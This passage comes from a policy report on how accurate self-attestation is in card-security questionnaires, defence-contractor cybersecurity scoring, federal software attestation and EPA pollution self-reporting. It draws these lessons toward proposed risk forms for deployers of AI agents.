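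Some of the errors were probably honest. Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, watched 12 developers complete labels for apps they had built. The developers made mistakes in both directions, sometimes declaring data that their app didn't collect. Developers gain nothing by over-declaring, so misunderstanding is a better explanation than deceit. The study is small, but it suggests a simple improvement for agent forms. Software could fill in the tools, permissions and recent actions, and the deployer would then correct any errors and add the purpose.

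## Card security: merchants' self-assessment questionnaires

Shops that accept payment cards were assessing their own security long before anyone deployed AI agents. Each shop describes how it takes payments, and that description determines which security requirements it must report on. Banks and card companies then rely on the answers from millions of businesses.

### Who needs an outside assessor

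The PCI Security Standards Council, an alliance of Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB, writes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, and has twelve main requirements on subjects such as encryption, access to card data and security testing. No US federal law requires compliance with the standard. Some states, including Nevada and Minnesota, do refer to it in their laws (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019, *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*).

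Card networks and banks, not the Council, decide how merchants must prove that they comply, as Malone (2025) explains in *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A*. They sort merchants into four levels by annual card transactions. The table shows typical thresholds alongside Visa's estimates for the United States in about 2014, taken from Digital Transactions' *A New Study Says More Than 30% of Big Merchants Are Not PCI-Compliant*.

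| Level | Card transactions a year | On-site assessor | Merchants | Share of Visa transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 6 million | Required | 450 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 to 6 million | Sometimes required | 972 | 13% |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million, online only | Not required | Not given | 5% |
| 4 | Fewer than 20,000 online, or up to 1 million otherwise | Not required | Over 5 million | 32% |

The on-site assessor is an outside specialist on the Council's approved list. Other merchants complete a questionnaire once a year, according to usd's *PCI Council Released Update of SAQ A* (2025). About 1,400 merchants in the top two levels handled 63% of Visa's transactions, so fairly few on-site visits could cover most of them.

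A merchant would struggle to understate its level, because its bank and the card network can count the transactions they process. A rule for AI agents could use a similar measure, such as the total payments an agent makes each month. But transaction volume is only a rough guide to risk. A small shop that stores every customer's card number gets less outside scrutiny than a large one that stores none.

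### Choosing a questionnaire

The PCI Security Standards Council publishes ten questionnaires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *PCI SSC Clarifies Obligations for Ecommerce Merchants That Outsource Payment Card Processing* (2025). Three cover online shops. The requirement counts in the table come from the Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire Instructions and Guidelines* (2025), except the count for SAQ D, the longest form. The security consultancy Dionach counted 252 requirements in SAQ D under version 4.0 of the standard.

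| How the shop takes payments | Form | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A payment provider runs the whole web page | SAQ A | 14 |
| The shop sends customers to the provider's page, or embeds the provider's payment form in its own page | SAQ A | 27 |
| The shop's website creates the payment form, but the customer's browser sends the card details straight to the provider | SAQ A-EP | 139 |
| The shop's website receives or stores card details | SAQ D | About 250 |

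To use SAQ A, an online merchant must confirm that it never handles card data electronically, that its payment provider complies with the standard, and that every element of the payment page comes directly from the provider. SAQ D is for any merchant that may assess itself but doesn't qualify for another questionnaire, and it has no comparable list of conditions.

These eligibility statements classify the merchant, and a small technical detail can make one false. If a developer at the clothing retailer adds one script to the payment page, the retailer no longer qualifies for SAQ A and should report on 139 requirements instead of 27. If nobody notices the change, the retailer may answer all 27 accurately without ever seeing the other 112.

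The merchant is responsible for choosing the right form, and the PCI Security Standards Council only encourages it to confirm the choice with its bank. Leaving out a single requirement can take more effort than choosing a shorter form. The Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Merchants and Attestation of Compliance* (2024) tells merchants to verify that a requirement doesn't apply and write an explanation before marking it "not applicable". A merchant that chooses the shorter SAQ A omits more than 200 requirements without having to explain each one.

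The short form is well justified for shops that never receive card numbers, because they can't lose a database of them. It also gives other shops a reason to stop collecting the numbers.

### The 2025 change to SAQ A

Outsourcing leaves some risk, because a criminal who breaks into a shop's website can add a script that copies card details as customers type them, or redirect customers to a fake payment page. In the presentation *What's New for PCI DSS v4.0 SAQs*, Council managers Bloomfield and Young (2023) gave "many SAQ A merchant breaches" as a reason for adding requirements to the form. One required merchants to manage the scripts on their payment pages, and another required a way to detect tampering.

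These two requirements were due to become mandatory on 31 March 2025. In January, the Council removed both from SAQ A, along with a related risk analysis, after merchants and others in the industry objected that they were too complex. It replaced them with an eligibility statement in which the merchant must confirm that its site is "not susceptible to attacks from scripts" that could affect its online shop.

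A month later, the Council described two ways to confirm this, which Elliott (2025) quotes in *FAQ 1588 Just Landed*. The merchant can use protective techniques such as those in the deleted requirements, or get confirmation from its payment provider. A merchant can therefore base its attestation on another company's.

The change replaced two claims about compliance with a claim that determines which form a shop can use. Taken literally, the new claim is more demanding, since hardly any shop can be sure that its site would withstand every script attack. But it is probably also easier to sign without doing any work. An honest shop that can't make the claim must fill in a form with at least 139 requirements, while a shop that signs without checking gets one with at most 27.

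Malone stresses that the requirements remain in the standard itself and that only the reporting changed. SAQ A kept another addition from version 4.0, a scan of the shop's website by an approved company every three months.

### What the bank reports to the card network

A merchant sends its questionnaire to its acquirer, the bank that handles its card payments. The acquirer then reports the merchant's status to the card networks, which have made acquirers responsible for ensuring that merchants comply.

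The Merchant Acquirers' Committee, an industry association, surveyed its members around 2014 and compared the results with the compliance rates that Visa published. Its estimates came from 25 acquirers with 1.14 million merchants, about 15% of the US total.

| Merchant level | Compliant, according to Visa | Compliant, according to the acquirers' study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 67% |
| 2 | 88% | 69% |
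| 3 | 61% | 67% |
| 4 | "Moderate" | 39% |

Branden Williams, the consultant who oversaw the study, told Digital Transactions that acquirers sometimes report a merchant as compliant when it may not be. One reason is that a network might fine the acquirer for a merchant's noncompliance. An acquirer may also consider a merchant low-risk even if it misses a few of the standard's 200-plus rules. Timing could explain part of the gap too, because merchants come up for assessment throughout the year.

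The gap was widest at level 1, where merchants must have an outside assessor. If over-reporting caused it, the network may receive an inaccurate report even after a careful assessment of a merchant. But the study is weak evidence of how often this happens. The committee discarded 75 of 100 responses as incomplete, and the remaining acquirers' clients may differ from Visa's merchants as a whole. At level 3, the acquirers' figure was higher than Visa's, which over-reporting can't explain.

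*Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) identifies another conflict of interest. The merchant is the acquirer's customer, so an acquirer that imposes severe penalties may lose the merchant's business. A company that sells AI agents would have a similar reason to be lenient if a regulator asked it to vouch for the businesses that deploy them.

The acquirers' study also suggests that fines do little to deter false answers. Only 119 of the 1.14 million merchants had suffered a breach in the previous year, or about one in 9,600. Two acquirers reported fines, which averaged $18,500 per incident. Even if every breach led to a fine of that size, the average merchant's expected fine would be about $2 a year. A breach has other costs, such as investigations and lawsuits, so a merchant stands to lose more than the fine. But Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal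 consequence for lying on the questionnaire, only the possibility of a fine after a breach.

### A test shop with 35 faults

The quarterly scans should catch some false answers. To test them, Rahaman and colleagues built an online shop with 35 security faults. Six concerned how the shop stored passwords and card details, which no remote scan can detect. Scanners could in principle detect the other 29, and the Council's rules required merchants to fix 26 of those.

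The researchers bought or trialled six commercial scanning services, four of which the Council had approved. Each service first scanned the shop with all its faults. The researchers then fixed only what the service required and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed.

| Scanner | Council-approved | Price per year | Faults detected, out of 29 | Faults left when the shop passed |
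|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | No | $804 | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $236 | 16 | 20 |

All six services certified a shop that still had serious faults. None detected that it sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection, or that an attacker could enter database commands through its login pages. Traffic records suggest that the scanners did look for faults of the second kind, but these are hard to find from outside, and general-purpose website scanners also missed most of them.

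The scanning services' leniency is harder to excuse. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which is an automatic failure under the Council's guidelines, but only scanners 2 and 5 required a fix. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient scanning company may attract more customers, a problem that also affects auditors whose clients pay them.

The sample of six services was small, and because scanners 1 and 4 used the same underlying technology, it included only three independent approved systems. The Council told the researchers that it regularly warns or removes approved scanners after customer complaints. It also passed the paper to the companies that run its approval tests.

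Better scanners would still leave most answers unchecked. Rahaman and colleagues reviewed the 340 questions in the 2018 version of SAQ D and concluded that a scanner could verify 31 of them. Most of the others concerned the merchant's policies or what its software can do, so a bank has to take the merchant's word for them unless an assessor visits.

### A scan of 1,203 real shops

In May 2019, the researchers ran their own scanner on 1,203 websites that accepted cards. It used 17 of the 29 tests, leaving out those that might disrupt a working site. Of the websites, 810 were popular sites in ten categories, and the other 393 came from the top and bottom of a list of the million most visited.

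The scanner found at least one fault on 94% of the sites. It found that 86% had at least one fault that should have prevented certification, and 43% had two or more such faults. The scanner seems to have been accurate, as the researchers found only one false alarm when they checked its results for 100 sites by hand.

The 86% figure probably overstates how dangerous these shops were. The most common disqualifying fault, found on 63% of the sites, was loading an external script without checking whether it had been altered. The scanner looked for this on each site's main page, which may not be where customers enter their card details. The standard also had no specific requirements for payment-page scripts until version 4.0, so it is debatable whether all these sites were breaking the rules in 2019.

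Faults that the researchers rated highly severe were much less common. For example, 14% of the sites accepted sensitive information over an unencrypted connection, and 9% ran a vulnerable version of a remote-access program. The highly severe faults totaled 334, so at most 28% of the sites had at least one.

The scan can't show how many merchants filled in their questionnaires falsely, because the researchers didn't have the questionnaires. They assumed most of the sites had passed an official scan but couldn't confirm it for each one. Some may never have needed a scan, since SAQ A didn't include the quarterly scan until version 4.0. A fault could also have appeared after a site passed, or the bank may not have read the scan report. Matching each fault to the merchant's latest form would distinguish between these explanations, but only acquirers and card networks hold the forms.

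### Compliance between annual assessments

The telecoms company Verizon, which also assesses merchants' security, has published compliance rates for more than a decade. Each rate is the share of organisations that have every applicable control in place at an interim check, which Verizon's assessors carry out several months before the annual assessment. The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from Verizon (2022), those for 2014 to 2017 from Digital Transactions' reports on Verizon's data, including *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*, and those for 2022 and 2023 from Park and Hastings.

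| Year | Fully compliant at the interim check |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 20% |
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |
| 2022 | 32.4% |
| 2023 | 14.3% |

Park and Hastings consider the 2023 drop temporary and attribute it to organisations preparing for version 4.0. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* concludes that fewer than half of organisations kept up a sustainable security programme during the roughly five years the previous version was in force.

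These rates cover organisations that had an outside assessor, so they don't measure how honestly small shops assess themselves. Verizon's database was also growing by only about 400 assessments a year in 2018. An organisation can fail the interim check and fix the problem before its annual assessment. Full compliance is also a strict test. In 2019 only 27.9% of organisations passed, yet Verizon put the "control gap", the share of required controls that were missing, at 7.7%.

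The rates do show how quickly an accurate attestation can become outdated. Verizon says some organisations let controls lapse and restore them just before the annual assessment. If organisations that expect a visit from an assessor do this, small shops that only fill in a form each year probably do too.

### Are weak sanctions to blame?

Park and Hastings argue that merchants neglect the standard because its penalties are weak. The Council publishes no schedule of fines, but industry sources put them at $5,000 to $100,000 a month. For a company with Meta's revenue of $134.9 billion, a year of the highest fines would be 0.00089% of revenue, while the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows fines of up to 4%. A small shop, however, might not survive a year of even the lowest fines.

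To test their argument, they compare the card standard with three sets of legal rules and find higher "success rates" for all three.

| Rules | "Success rate" | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | 32% | Organisations fully compliant at Verizon's interim check in 2022 |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | 92% | An estimate from the number of penalties |
| GDPR | 87% | An estimate from the number of penalties |
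| NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive | 70% | Member states expected to have passed the necessary laws by the end of 2025 |

Park and Hastings' comparison can't support their conclusion, because the four figures measure different things. For HIPAA and the GDPR, they calculate a success rate by dividing the number of penalties by the number of organisations, multiplying by 10,000 and subtracting the result from 1. HIPAA had 22 penalties in 2022 among an estimated 2.5 to 3 million organisations, which gives about 92%. Under this formula, a regulator that never punished anyone would have a success rate of 100%. The multiplier is also arbitrary. If it were 100,000, HIPAA's rate would fall to between 12% and 27%.

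Their recommendations don't depend on these figures. They want an independent authority, rather than the acquirer, to monitor merchants. They also prefer publishing merchants' compliance status to raising fines, since heavy fines might lead some businesses to stop accepting cards. Publication could deter noncompliance among merchants that worry about their reputation, but if the published status came from an unchecked questionnaire, it would also give them another reason to exaggerate their compliance.

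### Evidence that the standard reduces fraud

The controls probably help. In 2010, Verizon's breach investigators concluded that following the standard could greatly reduce breaches, according to Security Magazine's *Report Shows Organizations Still Challenged by PCI Security Compliance Requirements* (2010). In Verizon's 2018 report, only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed breach of card data had met the requirement to track and monitor access at the time of the breach, one of the company's analysts told eWeek. In the same report, 52.5% of the organisations that Verizon assessed in 2017 met every requirement, so at least that share met this one.

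The difference is large, but monitoring access may not have caused it. Organisations that monitor access carefully are probably better at security in general, and investigators may look harder for failings after a breach. Compliance also does not guarantee safety. The US retailer Target was officially compliant when thieves stole the details of 40 million cards in 2013.

Even if the controls work, the questionnaire reduces fraud only if it leads merchants to adopt them. An acquirer could test this by telling a random half of its small merchants that it will check their answers and comparing the two groups' security a year later.

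## Defence contracts: self-scored cybersecurity

Like the online shops, US defence contractors assess their own security, but for a few contractors both the score they filed and a later outside score are public. The defence scheme is also closer to the proposed rules for AI agents, because each contractor scores its own answers and files the result with a government that can inspect the contractor.

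The Department of Defense relies on about 200,000 private companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Many hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings. Those companies had until the end of 2017 to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST's SP 800-171. From 30 November 2020, new contracts also required them to file a score showing how fully they met those requirements.

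### How the score works

Under the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), a contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it doesn't meet.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Likely effect of a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Serious intrusion or theft of data | Limiting access to authorised users |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | Depends on how much is in place | Multi-factor authentication |
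| 3 | 14 | Specific and confined damage | Encrypting information on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect damage | Preventing the reuse of user names |
| No score possible | 1 | Nothing to assess | Having a written security plan |

A contractor that had a security plan but met none of the other 109 requirements would lose 313 points and score -203, the lowest possible result.

Partly meeting a requirement usually earns nothing. A contractor that has introduced multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) for 75% of its users still loses points, even if it has a plan to cover the rest. A company that has done three-quarters of the work on most requirements may think it is nearly finished when its correct score is far below zero. Some large scoring errors could come from contractors that gave themselves credit for unfinished work in good faith.

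The rules also leave contractors room to score themselves generously. A requirement with a "temporary deficiency" counts as met if the contractor has a proper plan to fix it, and there is no standard limit on how long the deficiency can last. The methodology requires the roll-out to be otherwise complete, but the contractor is the first to judge whether it is.

The department assigns each score a confidence level. It gives a contractor's own score, called a Basic assessment, "Low" confidence because the contractor generated it. In a Medium assessment, government staff read the contractor's security plan and look for descriptions that don't properly address a requirement. In a High assessment, they check the safeguards directly, preferably on site, for example by examining recent scans or asking for a login demonstration. The contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires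 contractors to give these assessors access to their facilities, systems and staff.

A High assessment begins with a fresh self-assessment, so the department should have many cases where it can compare a company's own score with its assessors' score. It doesn't appear to have published how often its assessors lowered a score, or by how much. Those figures would be among the best available evidence of how accurate self-attestation is.

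### What the Inspector General found

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) examined contractors' security directly. Auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, although not as a statistical sample. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired or the company didn't keep the relevant information on its own systems. Among the remaining nine, they found problems including weak passwords, missing multi-factor authentication and unfixed security flaws.

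The audit also found that contracting offices had no process for verifying contractors' security and didn't always know which contracts involved controlled information. The 110 requirements apply only to companies that hold such information. The government shared the blame for the failure to identify those companies, because a contractor that received unmarked documents could honestly conclude that it had nothing to protect.

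Three years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) assessed selected safeguards at ten universities and other research contractors.

| Problem | Contractors with the problem, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Didn't restrict removable media, such as USB drives | 5 |
| Didn't enforce multi-factor authentication or strong passwords | 4 |
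| Didn't disable inactive accounts | 4 |
| Didn't find and fix security flaws promptly | 3 |
| Didn't encrypt workstation hard drives | 2 |
| Lacked physical security controls | 2 |
| Didn't monitor network traffic and scan for viruses | 1 |
| Had no incident response plan | 1 |

At least half of the contractors passed on each line, and together they failed 22 of the 80 checks. That is a poor result for safeguards the auditors considered critical, but it is far from total neglect.

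Neither audit tested the accuracy of filed scores, because the contracts the auditors reviewed predated the requirement to file a score. The audits tested an older, weaker form of self-attestation, in which a company bidding for work represented that it would meet the requirements. The Inspector General wanted contracting officers to start checking these older contracts too. The department's head of contracting policy objected to the administrative and financial burden, and the same objection was raised again in 2026.

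### MORSECORP: from 104 to -142

MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. According to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) with the company, it filed a score of 104 on 21 January 2021. In May 2022 it hired a consultant to compare its security with the requirements. On 27 July the consultant reported a score of -142 and said that the company had fully implemented only about 22% of the controls.

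MORSECORP left its score of 104 on file. In January 2023 its head of security, whom Foley & Lardner (2025) identify as Kevin Berich, sued the company under the False Claims Act, a federal law against knowingly billing the government under false pretences. The government served a subpoena in March. In June, almost 11 months after the consultant's report, MORSECORP replaced the 104 with a 57 from an outside assessor. Its score rose to 82 in October and to 110 in May 2024.

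The company agreed to pay $4.6 million, half of it restitution. Berich's share was $851,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

The facts MORSECORP admitted don't show what its staff believed when they filed the first score. The company had no consolidated security plan until 21 January 2021, the day it filed, so the score of 104 may have been more hopeful than deceitful. Its silence after July 2022 is much harder to explain innocently. The consultant had told the company that the score was wrong, but it didn't correct the official record until after an employee had sued and the government had begun to investigate.

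Once it was under pressure, MORSECORP took only 22 months to raise its score from -142 to a perfect score. It could evidently meet the requirements, at least once it had a strong reason to.

### LOGZONE: from 110 to -170

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, had two Navy contracts for inventory and facilities work at a space centre in Mississippi. According to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with LOGZONE, the company filed a perfect score of 110 on 13 October 2021, and the Defense Contract Management Agency gave it -170 in a Medium assessment completed on 2 February 2024, almost 28 months later. Under the scoring rules, a contractor must fail at least 76 of the 110 requirements to score that low.

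A Medium assessment consists mainly of reading the contractor's security plan, so the assessors may have found most of the problems in LOGZONE's own paperwork. That is encouraging for a regulator with few inspectors, because reviewing documents costs much less than a visit. But a document review can also give a low score to a company whose security is better than its paperwork. In this case, the government alleged that important safeguards were missing and that LOGZONE knew this while it kept billing the Navy.

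In June 2026 LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, or 74% of the $682,193 it had received under the two contracts. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* states that the claims are allegations only and that nobody has determined liability. The last invoice in the case dates from March 2025, so the Navy contracts continued for more than a year after the government's assessment, despite its very bad result.

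### Why prosecutions don't give an error rate

These two cases can't show how common false scores are, because the number of investigators and willing whistleblowers limits how many cases prosecutors can settle. If 10,000 contractors had filed scores, prosecutors might settle two cases whether 100 or 5,000 of the scores were wildly wrong.

Prosecutors also have good reason to choose extreme cases. A contractor that files 90 when its true score is 60 is a less attractive target than one that files 110 when its true score is -170, and it can more easily attribute the gap to a difference of interpretation. The typical wrong score is therefore probably much closer to the truth than MORSECORP's or LOGZONE's. A small number of settlements isn't evidence that contractors are honest either, since most false scores may never be discovered.

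Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) notes that the LOGZONE case came from the government's own assessment, whereas a whistleblower started the MORSECORP case. The LOGZONE settlement was also the first of its kind to be publicly reported in a fiscal year already more than eight months old, and so few prosecutions leave nearly all scores untested.

The department could measure the error rate by sending assessors to check a random sample of filed scores. It would have to use the scores already on file, because a contractor that knows assessors are coming may correct its score first. The difference between the old score and the corrected one would show how much error contractors can find when they expect a check.

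### CMMC and its suspension

The Inspector General's 2019 audit led the department to create the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. The department simplified the programme in 2024 and began phasing it in on 10 November 2025. Phase I relies on self-assessment. Contractors with controlled information must assess themselves against the 110 requirements every three years and affirm each year that they still comply. Phase II, due a year later, would have required many of them to hire a private assessor.

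The Department of War suspended Phase II of CMMC on 13 July 2026. The department's *About CMMC* lists the aims of the suspension as faster procurement, lower barriers for small, medium and non-traditional businesses, and less "bureaucratic compliance". The 110 requirements still apply, and the department enforces them through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments".

Cost was the main complaint. According to Small Business Administration estimates that the department cited (MeriTalk, 2026), a small firm would spend $593,800 per certification if it needed an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it could assess itself. On these figures, removing the outside assessor saves about $205,000, or 35%. The other 65% is the cost of complying and documenting compliance, which a firm that reports honestly must still pay under the suspension. A firm that overstates its score could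 avoid much of that cost too, and it now has less reason to expect an outside assessment.

There may also have been too few assessors. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the programme needed thousands of assessment organisations instead of around 100. GAO had warned in March that the department hadn't assessed how to deal with a shortage, and that frequent waivers could undermine the programme. The quality of the assessors was also uncertain. A 2025 Inspector General audit, described by the lawyer Shaw (2026), found that the department hadn't properly applied its procedures for vetting them.

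SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-171 Assessment*, a vendor's guide, reports that the revised clauses contracting officers now use no longer require a current self-assessment score before an award. Phase I of CMMC can still require one.

### The accreditation body's case for outside assessment

The Cyber AB, a non-profit, is the only body that may accredit CMMC's private assessors, and it would lose most of its purpose if the department abandoned outside assessment. Its August reply to the department's request for comments, *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), called self-attestation a "failed methodology" even with the False Claims Act as a deterrent. The reply said the department had empirical evidence of this, but it gave no figures.

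The Cyber AB is more persuasive when it describes its own experience. It had to meet the same 110 requirements, and it concedes that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest inside organisations. The staff who run a company's security also report on it, and their managers may treat every gap they disclose as the staff's own failure. This can distort a score even when the company as a whole does not want to deceive anyone. An engineer who built an AI agent and then fills in its risk form would have the same conflict of interest.

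The Cyber AB also argues that small firms can cope, since about 80% of the assessment organisations are small businesses that have had to meet the requirements themselves. But cybersecurity is their trade, and a machine shop with 20 employees would find the work harder.

By August the programme had over 110 assessment organisations and over 1,100 certified assessors, and about 2,000 contractors had obtained certificates since early 2025. Each assessment needs at least three certified assessors, so 1,100 people could staff about 370 assessments at a time. The Cyber AB suggests reducing the minimum to two, which would raise that number to about 550. It also suggests replacing the months-long government background check with a commercial one.

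The Cyber AB's proposal on reassessment matters more for AI agents. A contractor that significantly changes its certified system must pay for a complete new assessment, which The Cyber AB says discourages companies from improving their security. The proposal would let assessors examine only what had changed and would reward contractors that monitor their controls continuously. Agents change so often that a full reassessment each time would cost their deployers even more and give them a strong reason to call every change minor.

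In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, also opposed loosening the standard. The current chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments, so their support isn't surprising. Davies wanted a more dynamic programme that depended less on assessments at a single point in time, which is close to what The Cyber AB had proposed. In late October the task force reviewing CMMC outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

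### Higher scores, lower confidence

A 2026 survey of 302 defence contractors suggests that many doubt their own scores. Merrill Research conducted it for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services and so benefits if contractors feel unsure of themselves. MeriTalk gives the results for several years.

| Year | Average score | Very or extremely confident that their score was accurate |
|---|---|---|
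| 2022 | -25 | Not given |
| 2023 | -15 | Not given |
| 2024 | -12 | 94% |
| 2025 | 33 | 89% |
| 2026 | 51 | 65% |

Contractors may have raised their scores because CMMC was approaching, without improving their security to match. But confidence could also have fallen because contractors became better informed. Phase I requires a yearly affirmation, and someone who has to affirm a score may examine it more closely and find reasons to doubt it. The share of contractors who found the requirements very difficult to understand fell from 52% to 40% in a year, which fits the second explanation. The survey can't separate the two explanations, and changes in who answered it could account for part of the trend.

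The averages also give some support to self-reporting. A contractor with a score of 51 has lost 59 points, enough to cover 11 of the most serious failures, although its contract requires it to meet every requirement. Until 2025 the average was below zero. Many contractors were therefore willing to report that they fell far short, even though the report could be used as evidence against them. The old filing rule may have helped, because it required a current score but not a high one. A form for AI agents that gave lighter controls to low scorers would give less reason to be frank.

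Only 67% of the respondents had filed a score, so the averages leave out a third of the sample, and that third may well be less prepared. Among contractors that had gone through an outside assessment, 63% said they had passed on the first attempt. The other 37% had presumably expected to pass, and nearly all of the assessed contractors had paid a consultant or service provider to help them prepare. Contractors that sought assessment early were probably better prepared than most, so the failure rate among the rest could be higher.

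### The software attestation form

The US government tried a simpler form of self-attestation for the software it buys. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain a statement from each producer that it followed secure development practices. In March 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a common form for the producer's chief executive or a delegate to sign.

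In January 2025, President Biden ordered producers to submit evidence supporting their attestations and told CISA to check a sample, which would have shown how many were true. President Trump cancelled both measures in June. In January 2026, the budget office withdrew the attestation requirement itself in memorandum M-26-05, arguing that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the form.

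## Pollution: what plants report about themselves

The Pentagon has to examine a contractor's systems or paperwork to find out whether its security score is accurate. Pollution, however, leaves the plant, so a satellite or a nearby air monitor can measure some of it without the owner's help. This has let researchers compare plants' reports with independent measurements.

### What plants have to report

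The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the state agencies that enforce its rules can't put an inspector at every pipe and chimney, so they rely on plants for much of their data.

| Document | What the plant states | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge monitoring report | How much of each pollutant its wastewater contains | Whether it has broken its permit |
| Toxics Release Inventory form | How much of each listed chemical it released that year | What the public learns about the plant |
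| "Synthetic minor" permit | How it will keep its emissions below a threshold | Whether it escapes stricter air permits |

A factory that discharges wastewater into a river needs a permit that limits each pollutant. It samples its own water, has a laboratory analyse the samples and sends the results to the regulator, often monthly. In each report the factory states whether it complied, so it has to report its own violations. Many of the laboratories must also analyse test samples each year without knowing what they contain. This shows whether a laboratory can measure accurately, but not whether the factory took its samples on a typical day.

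The Toxics Release Inventory publishes what plants release so that neighbours, investors and journalists can react, but it doesn't limit those releases. As GAO explains in *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, a plant that uses more than a certain amount of a listed chemical must either file a detailed form or certify on a shorter one that it doesn't need to. A plant that files the shorter form is therefore making a claim about its own classification, much as an online shop does when it chooses the shortest card-security questionnaire.

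### Plants that promise to stay below the threshold

Under US air law, a plant is generally a "major source" if it emits, or could emit at full capacity, at least 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The threshold is lower for hazardous pollutants (10 tons of a single one or 25 tons of a combination) and in areas with poor air. Major sources face costly permit requirements.

A plant that could emit 150 tons can avoid the requirements for major sources by accepting an enforceable limit of 95 tons, for example. It might run for fewer hours or install equipment that burns off the gas. Regulators call such a plant a synthetic minor source, because only the limit makes it minor. The United States had 27,498 synthetic minor sources and 12,282 major sources in 2019, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021).

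The arrangement can reduce pollution as well as paperwork, but lighter treatment is justified only if the limit works and somebody can tell when the plant exceeds it. A retailer makes a similar arrangement when it caps its agent's refunds at $20 to qualify for a lower tier.

The inspector general's auditors examined the 30 permits, containing 523 limits, held by 16 natural gas facilities in Colorado and Oklahoma. Under EPA's guidance, a permit should set a technically accurate limit, a time period and a method for checking compliance. Of the 30 permits, 23 did not fully meet the guidance.

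| Problem | Limits affected, out of 523 |
|---|---|
| Too little documentation to tell whether the limit was accurate | 96 |
| Too little monitoring to show that pollution controls worked as assumed | 55 |
| No stated method for determining compliance | 26 |
| A time period that didn't follow the guidance | 25 |

A small error in an assumption can move a plant across the threshold. Suppose a facility would emit 1,900 tons a year without controls, and its permit assumes that a burner destroys 95% of the gas. On that assumption, the facility emits 95 tons and is a minor source. If the burner destroys only 94%, the facility emits 114 tons and should be a major source. In 20 cases, the auditors found that a permit assumed an efficiency of at least 95% without a manufacturer's guarantee, test result or other supporting evidence.

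If a permit doesn't specify how to check a limit, a plant that finds itself over the limit can switch to a method that gives a lower estimate of its emissions. A vague limit on an AI agent would have the same weakness. "Refunds capped at $20" would let the agent send one customer ten refunds of $19 in an afternoon unless the rule also capped the total over a set period.

Colorado and Oklahoma had inspected all 16 facilities on schedule, but for some limits an inspector would have found no suitable record to check. EPA did not routinely review these permits. The auditors didn't measure emissions, so they couldn't say how many of the facilities had exceeded the threshold. Also, 16 facilities in one industry can't represent 27,498.

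A second audit concerned plants with emission limits between 80% and 100% of the major-source threshold. EPA expects state and local agencies to list these plants and inspect them at least every five years. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight Agencies...* (2024) found that agencies in Texas and southern California had not identified them. The auditors found 18 plants in Texas and 109 in southern California that seemed to fit the definition. Over six years, inspectors had not visited 11 of the Texas plants or 27 of the California plants.

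Texas replied that no law required it to track these plants, while the Californian agency disputed that its 109 plants belonged in the category. EPA didn't settle the dispute, despite repeated requests from the auditors. To avoid this, a regulator that wanted to inspect agents scoring just below a cut-off would need to define the group in advance and require somebody to keep the list.

### Testing the toxics inventory

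De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with chemical concentrations measured by EPA air monitors. Plants had reported large reductions, but the monitors didn't always show similar ones.

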